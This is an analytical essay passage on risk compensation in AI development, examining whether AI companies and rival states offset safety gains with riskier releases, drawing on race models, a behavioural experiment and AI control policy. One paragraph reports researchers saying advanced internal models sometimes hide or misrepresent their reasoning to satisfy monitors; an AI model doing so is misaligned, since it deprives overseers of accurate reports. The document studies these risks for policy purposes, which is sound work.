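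Some of this evidence is weak. Both companies were mostly describing what they might do, and the employees were anonymous. TechSpot points out that OpenAI never said when its slowdown began or when it would return to normal speed, and suspects that political pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders played a part. The pause also followed an embarrassing incident, and that kind of caution faded within a few years in coal mines and drug companies.

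Even so, these reports are hard to reconcile with the view that developers immediately offset every safety gain by taking more risk. They also undermine the reply that there is nothing to offset, because a better safeguard could lead a company to release a finished model that it has held back as too risky. OpenAI has said that its largest run will go ahead once it has more evidence that its safeguards work and its models are aligned. Developers' restraint in 2026 could therefore make them more likely to respond to safety gains by taking more risk in 2027.

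OpenAI is also applying the reasoning behind its release rules to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release as defense in depth. As the Macondo blowout showed, people responsible for one safeguard may take less care because they trust the others.

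Safety measures that use less computing power could also increase risk by letting developers do more work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If better methods cut this to 5 percent, the company could do about 14 percent more monitored work with the same total computing power (1.20 ÷ 1.05). Total risk would also rise by about 14 percent if each hour of work remained equally dangerous, although OpenAI could use the freed computing power for closer monitoring instead.

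Counting public releases would miss some of these responses. Employees at both companies have debated keeping the strongest models for internal use only, and the Hugging Face hack involved models the public could not use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that stopped releasing models but used them for more of its own research could still be taking more risk.

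### Why studies of drivers transfer poorly

Some findings about individuals seem relevant to AI companies. The companies meet most of James Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, since they know when their safeguards improve, earn money by releasing models, and can rewrite their own safety frameworks. This is a reason to expect them to offset some of their safety gains, but it doesn't show how much.

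Researchers studying seat-belt laws could compare many states and thousands of deaths, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and they make poor comparison groups for one another. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that advances spread between them through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. If one company develops a better safeguard, its rivals may soon have it too.

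AI also improves too quickly for simple before-and-after comparisons. A car is about as fast a year after getting new tires as it was before. By contrast, Fable 5.1 scored 32 percent on one difficult coding test, and Fable 5.2, released about two months later, scored 49 percent. If a company improves its safeguards and then releases a stronger model, it might have released that model even without the better safeguards.

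There is no agreed way to measure the risk, and there is no record of catastrophes to count. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Redwood Research expects that companies' risk assessments would almost certainly be inaccurate if a law required companies to show that their risk was below some limit.

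The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. A tire grips the same whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but according to researchers who spoke to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a deceptive account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A company could therefore release a model because it mistakenly believes the model has become safer.

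AI companies face pressure from rivals and investors that most drivers do not. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". This pressure gives companies a reason to offset any safety gain by taking more risk, but it also gives them a reason to take more risk when safety hasn't improved, so an increase in risk is weak evidence of compensation.

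A driver also decides alone whether to speed up, whereas a safeguard at an AI company may reassure the executives but not the researchers who built it. Some of the people Mills interviewed thought their companies could solve the control problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Redwood Research describes how a company's motives could weaken the link between how well its safeguards work and what it is willing to release. A company that shares its safety researchers' beliefs will choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. A company that mainly wants to satisfy worried employees, regulators or the public will choose whatever measures reassure them. A visible but weak safeguard could then make a riskier release acceptable, while a much better one that outsiders don't understand might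 make no difference.

Redwood Research also gives a reason why AI companies might add to safety gains instead of offsetting them. If extra progress is worth less to a company the more progress it has already made, a company that becomes more capable should spend more on safety. A developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release and still be ahead, though the lead may not last long once its methods spread.

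### Telling compensation from ordinary progress

The most useful observations would be ones where compensation and ordinary progress predict different things.

| Observation | If the company is compensating | If it is ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards improve for biology but not cybersecurity | Access widens mainly for biology | Access widens about equally for both |
| Testers discover that a safeguard doesn't work | The company restricts access again | Access stays as it was |
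| A finished model is waiting for a safeguard | The release date follows the safeguard's | The release date follows the original schedule |
| Monitoring becomes much cheaper | The company runs more risky work | The amount of risky work keeps to its earlier trend |

The comparison between biology and cybersecurity is probably the most promising, because it can be made within one company's model. Competition, investors and general improvements in AI would affect both subjects, though not necessarily to the same degree. Anthropic already has separate safeguards and access programs for the two. A researcher would need to know when each safeguard improved, how many people gained access, and how often misuse succeeded.

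A broken safeguard is a good test of whether developers offset safety gains, because it removes a gain without making the model less capable. Companies can adjust a model that customers reach over the internet, and Guest and colleagues urge them to preserve that ability so they can correct a bad release. But a company might also restrict access because of bad publicity or a government order, as happened with Fable 5, so the reason for a restriction matters as much as its timing.

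Developers could make all of these tests more convincing by writing down their plans in advance. Before testing a new safeguard, a company could record which model it would release, and to how many people, if the safeguard worked and if it failed. Researchers could then compare the two plans. The difference between them would still be somewhat overstated, since a company may say that it would wait for a safeguard and then find a reason not to.

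The companies already have much of the necessary information. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees and publishes redacted versions. If a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy. The reviewers assess whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk is sound, and they could also ask what the company would have released if its newest safeguards had failed.

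## States competing to develop AI

A government that holds back a risky AI model may lose power to an enemy, while a company may lose customers. While working on the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and urged the American government to wait for more calculations. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, his colleagues showed that this was improbable, but they remained worried until after the first test. The government went ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. But rivalry explains only some of the risk-taking, since the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

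Unlike a driver, who weighs the time he saves against the danger of a crash, a state racing to develop AI weighs the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone against the risk of losing to a particular opponent. Waiting doesn't remove the danger of a disaster, because the opponent may go ahead anyway, so the state may accept a risk that it would refuse if it had no rival.

### The model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe

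Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe analyze this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the research organization GovAI. In their analysis, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Both learn more about it over time, at an unpredictable pace, so the one behind may catch up. At each stage, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a safer version, or use the most capable version it can build. The states face a safety-performance tradeoff because the most capable version gives a state the best chance of winning but is the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

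The choice depends on how hostile the states are, meaning how much worse it is for each to lose than to win. An invented example, which leaves out the rival's reactions, shows why. Suppose a disaster costs a state 100 and winning costs it nothing. If there is no disaster, the state wins 30 percent of the time if it waits, 50 percent with the safer version and 80 percent with the capable one. Waiting never causes a disaster, and the safer version causes one 2 percent of the time. The state chooses the option with the lowest expected cost:

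expected cost = (100 × chance of disaster) + (cost of losing × chance of losing)

The table shows what the state does, and the resulting chance of disaster, as researchers make the capable version safer.

| Chance that the capable version causes a disaster | Losing costs 5 | Losing costs 30 | Losing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Waits: 0% | Safer version: 2% | Safer version: 2% |
| 20% | Waits: 0% | Safer version: 2% | Capable version: 20% |
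| 10% | Waits: 0% | Capable version: 10% | Capable version: 10% |
| 5% | Waits: 0% | Capable version: 5% | Capable version: 5% |
| 1% | Capable version: 1% | Capable version: 1% | Capable version: 1% |

When the penalty for losing is 30, cutting the capable version's risk from 20 to 10 percent raises the actual risk from 2 to 10 percent, because the state switches from the safer version to the capable one. Further improvements then lower the actual risk, since the state has no riskier version to switch to. But the actual risk doesn't return to 2 percent until the capable version's risk has fallen to that level.

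When the penalty for losing is 60, the same improvement from 20 to 10 percent halves the actual risk, because the more hostile state was already using the capable version and the improvement doesn't change its decision. Safety work is therefore more likely to reduce risk when hostility is high. This doesn't make hostility desirable, because the risk in the right-hand column is never lower than in the other two.

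Stafford and colleagues conclude that when competitors are not using the riskiest technologies, the benefit of making those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". The result resembles the dangerous valley that AI companies face, except that the state in this example would suffer the full harm of a disaster and takes the risk because it fears losing.

A rival can increase risk by more than the table shows. If one state adopts the capable version, the other is more likely to lose if it waits, so it may adopt it too. A state may also act early because it expects its rival to be reckless and wants to end the race first.

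The behavior of the state that is behind also depends on how far behind it is and how hostile the rivalry is. If hostility is moderate, or the state has little chance of winning, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the state is close behind, it cuts corners for a chance of winning. In that case, catching up reduces the shared risk, because the state can compete with a version it understands better. This matters when deciding whether to share safety research with a rival, a question that also arose with nuclear safety devices. Sharing it with a state that is already cutting corners would probably reduce the danger, but sharing it with one that is holding back could lead that state to start using the technology.

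### A breakthrough in the interactive version

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents an interactive version of a closely related model. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built it with Trager, describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make many but not all AI systems act according to human values. Every company and government learns the method, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

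Suppose each point of performance adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, and competitors have settled on 10 points and a 10 percent risk. The breakthrough halves the risk per point, so the risk would fall to 5 percent if nobody changed their performance level. But each competitor can now add performance with less extra risk, and if they all go to 20 points, the risk is back at 10 percent and the offset share is 100 percent.

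Competitors offset less of the safety gain near what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, beyond which extra performance is too expensive to be practical. If that boundary is at 12 points, competitors who start at 10 can add only 2. The risk falls from 10 to 6 percent, and the offset share is 20 percent. If they were already at 12 points because they cared little about safety, the risk falls from 12 to 6 percent and they offset nothing. The boundary has the same effect as the cap in Trammell's one-actor model. However, the boundary could move if the safety method also helps researchers build more capable systems.

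Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the web app's model, this can happen only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is less optimistic, probably because competitors in its model choose among a few distinct versions, so a small safety improvement can cause a large jump in performance. In the web app, they can raise performance a little at a time. Some government decisions are similarly gradual, such as how much computing power to buy. A modest safety gain could do harm when the decision is closer to all-or-nothing, such as whether to let a weapon fire without human approval.

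### Knowledge of rivals and cheaper computing

How much restraint states show before a safety improvement arrives depends partly on what they know about each other. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state has a given level of capability, and investing in safety reduces its performance in the race. When states can see each other's capabilities, a state that is far behind usually has little reason to cut corners on safety. Open information is therefore safer than secrecy in most cases.

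The exception is when two states are very hostile to each other and a small lead can decide the race. If they discover that they are nearly tied, they cut safety drastically. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, up to 100 percent. With hostility at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 10 percent chance.

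Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The example supports the model only loosely, because building more missiles differs from making each one less safe.

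The race is also more dangerous if the eventual loser can cause a disaster, as seems likely with AI. Each state's safety work then protects it less, because it is still exposed to the other's carelessness, so both states do less of this work.

The price of computing power can push safety in either direction. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competitors buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Suppose lower prices let them double both. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by

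2^(α − θβ)

Here α is how quickly safety improves with more computing power, β is how quickly performance improves, and θ is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 29 percent when θ is 2 and rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when competitors could choose a new split. For identical competitors, cheaper computing reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β. They checked their results by solving the model numerically for many settings, but did not prove them in general.

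Neither result is about risk compensation in the strict sense, since better information and cheaper chips do not in themselves make a technology safer.

### An experiment on an idealized AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave when the level of danger changes but the competition stays the same. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

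In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone farther won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

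The winner could lose everything in a "setback". The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk | Participants analyzed | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Approximate setback risk for a winner who chose Unsafe that often |
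|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

This directly tests risk compensation, which predicts more Unsafe choices when the maximum setback risk is 60 percent than when it is 90 percent. The two groups behaved almost identically. If choices had stayed the same, the lower maximum would have cut the setback risk from 51 to 34 percent. The risk actually fell to 33 percent, so the offset share is about zero. Players could have compensated much more, since choosing Unsafe in every round under the lower maximum would have raised the risk to 60 percent. Given sampling error, the true offset share could still be as high as perhaps 20 percent.

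People chose Unsafe more often at a 10 percent risk than at 60 percent, but this offset only about 3 percent of the reduction in risk. They couldn't have offset much more than 16 percent, because even a player who always chose Unsafe had only a 10 percent risk. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people would compensate heavily if they could.

The 10 percent group is also weaker evidence because the researchers added it after seeing the earlier results. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant when the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

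An opponent's previous choice mattered more than the level of risk. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. Matching an opponent differs from compensation because it can increase risk even if nobody has made the technology safer. But it could also spread compensation. If one side takes more risk because it has a better safeguard, the other may do the same without having the safeguard.

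The evidence about falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates link being behind to a slightly lower chance of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance and describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

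### From players to states

The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to the models. Each participant also saw only one level of risk, whereas a government would usually know that a technology had become safer.

The lack of compensation between 90 and 60 percent also may not carry over to states because a defense ministry with analysts might calculate more carefully than the participants did, and therefore compensate more. In a simplified version of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed, players who maximized their earnings would begin with Safe at 90 percent but with Unsafe at 60. The participants did not show that difference.

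Models of states competing to develop AI treat each state as one decision-maker that knows the risks and acts consistently, but in practice a president, generals, export officials and private companies all make decisions about AI. A general may trust a safeguard that the president doesn't know about. Companies also do much of the development, so their release frameworks may determine how capable the available systems are before any government has to make a decision.

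### If governments believed that AI control was solved

Suppose officials in the United States and China come to believe that researchers have solved AI control, meaning that people can reliably direct and stop even the most capable systems. This belief would make a government less cautious only where it had been holding back for fear of losing control. A shortage of chips or electricity would limit the government as much as before.

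Military decision-making is the clearest area in which states might offset safety gains by taking more risk. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, though neither side explained how this would work. If the governments are keeping humans involved because they don't trust AI, they would have much less reason to do so if they believed the problem of controlling it was solved. They might still keep the rule because they want a person to be accountable.

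Other signs of restraint between the two governments are weaker. At their White House summit in September, Xi called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The governments had just held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could help contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige either government to slow down.

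Several writers think that states are already showing little restraint. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the puzzle that the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly shows that, once the market is large enough, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

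If those descriptions are right, governments are like the state in the right-hand column of the first table. A real solution to the control problem would then lower the risk with little or no offset. A false belief that the problem was solved would lead to less added risk-taking, because governments would have less restraint to give up. That belief could still do harm by crowding out safety research, if governments cut their own because they thought the work was finished.

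A false belief that the risk has fallen is most dangerous to a government that has been careful. In the first table, suppose that losing carries a penalty of 30 and the capable version has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If officials wrongly think that chance has fallen to 5 percent, they switch to the capable version, which raises the actual risk from 2 to 20 percent.

Even a correct belief that AI can be controlled could make a race worse. A rival that wins with powerful, obedient AI could gain a lasting advantage, whereas it may gain nothing if the AI escapes its control. Solving control would therefore increase the harm from losing. In the first table, raising that harm from 30 to 60 makes a state adopt the capable version at a 20 percent risk instead of waiting for the risk to fall to 10 percent. The state is responding to a more threatening rival and might do the same if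 its own AI were no safer, so this is not risk compensation.

Solving control would also leave other dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people could misuse AI that does what they intend, or gradually hand so much power to AI systems that society no longer controls itself. A government that relaxed all its precautions because control was solved would lose protection against these dangers too.

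The two governments might disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Jensen and colleagues studied competitors who disagree in this way. Giving cheaper computing to the competitor who thinks safety is hard is better for overall safety than giving it to the other, but only if the disagreement is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. So there may be no simple rule about which side outsiders should help.

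*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere perception that a rival is months from AGI can be destabilizing, because governments will act on rumors. If one government said it had solved the problem of controlling AI, a rival might conclude that a powerful system was about to be deployed and hurry to respond, even if the claim was false.

### Government decisions that could be observed

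Some of the relevant decisions would leave public traces:

- **Human approval:** A government might let one kind of weapon act without human approval soon after a safeguard for that weapon passed its tests, while keeping the rule for other weapons. That would suggest compensation. If it dropped the rule for all of them after a rival did, rivalry would be a better explanation.
- **Access to models:** The American order that suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a decision of this kind. When a government lifts such an order, it could say which safeguard had changed its mind.
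- **Testing requirements:** A legislature or agency could shorten a mandatory safety review because AI had become easier to control. The date and stated reason would be public, although officials might cite safety when their real concern was speed.
- **Spending and computing power:** A government might move money from safety research to new capabilities. This could be crowding out instead of compensation, so an observer would also need to know whether it had begun to use riskier systems.

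A good way to test for risk compensation would be to find a safeguard that one of the two leading states in AI had before the other. If only the state with the safeguard loosened its rules, compensation would be a plausible cause. If the other state loosened its rules later, rivalry could be the reason. But the two states, like the leading AI companies, are poor comparison groups for each other.

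Secrecy probably hinders research on this question more than the small number of states does. Military AI programs are likely to be at least as hard for outsiders to study as Pakistan's nuclear locks. Public statements about human control may also differ from what commanders do. The strongest evidence would be records showing which uses a government rejected as too dangerous before it learned of a safety improvement, and which of those it approved afterward.
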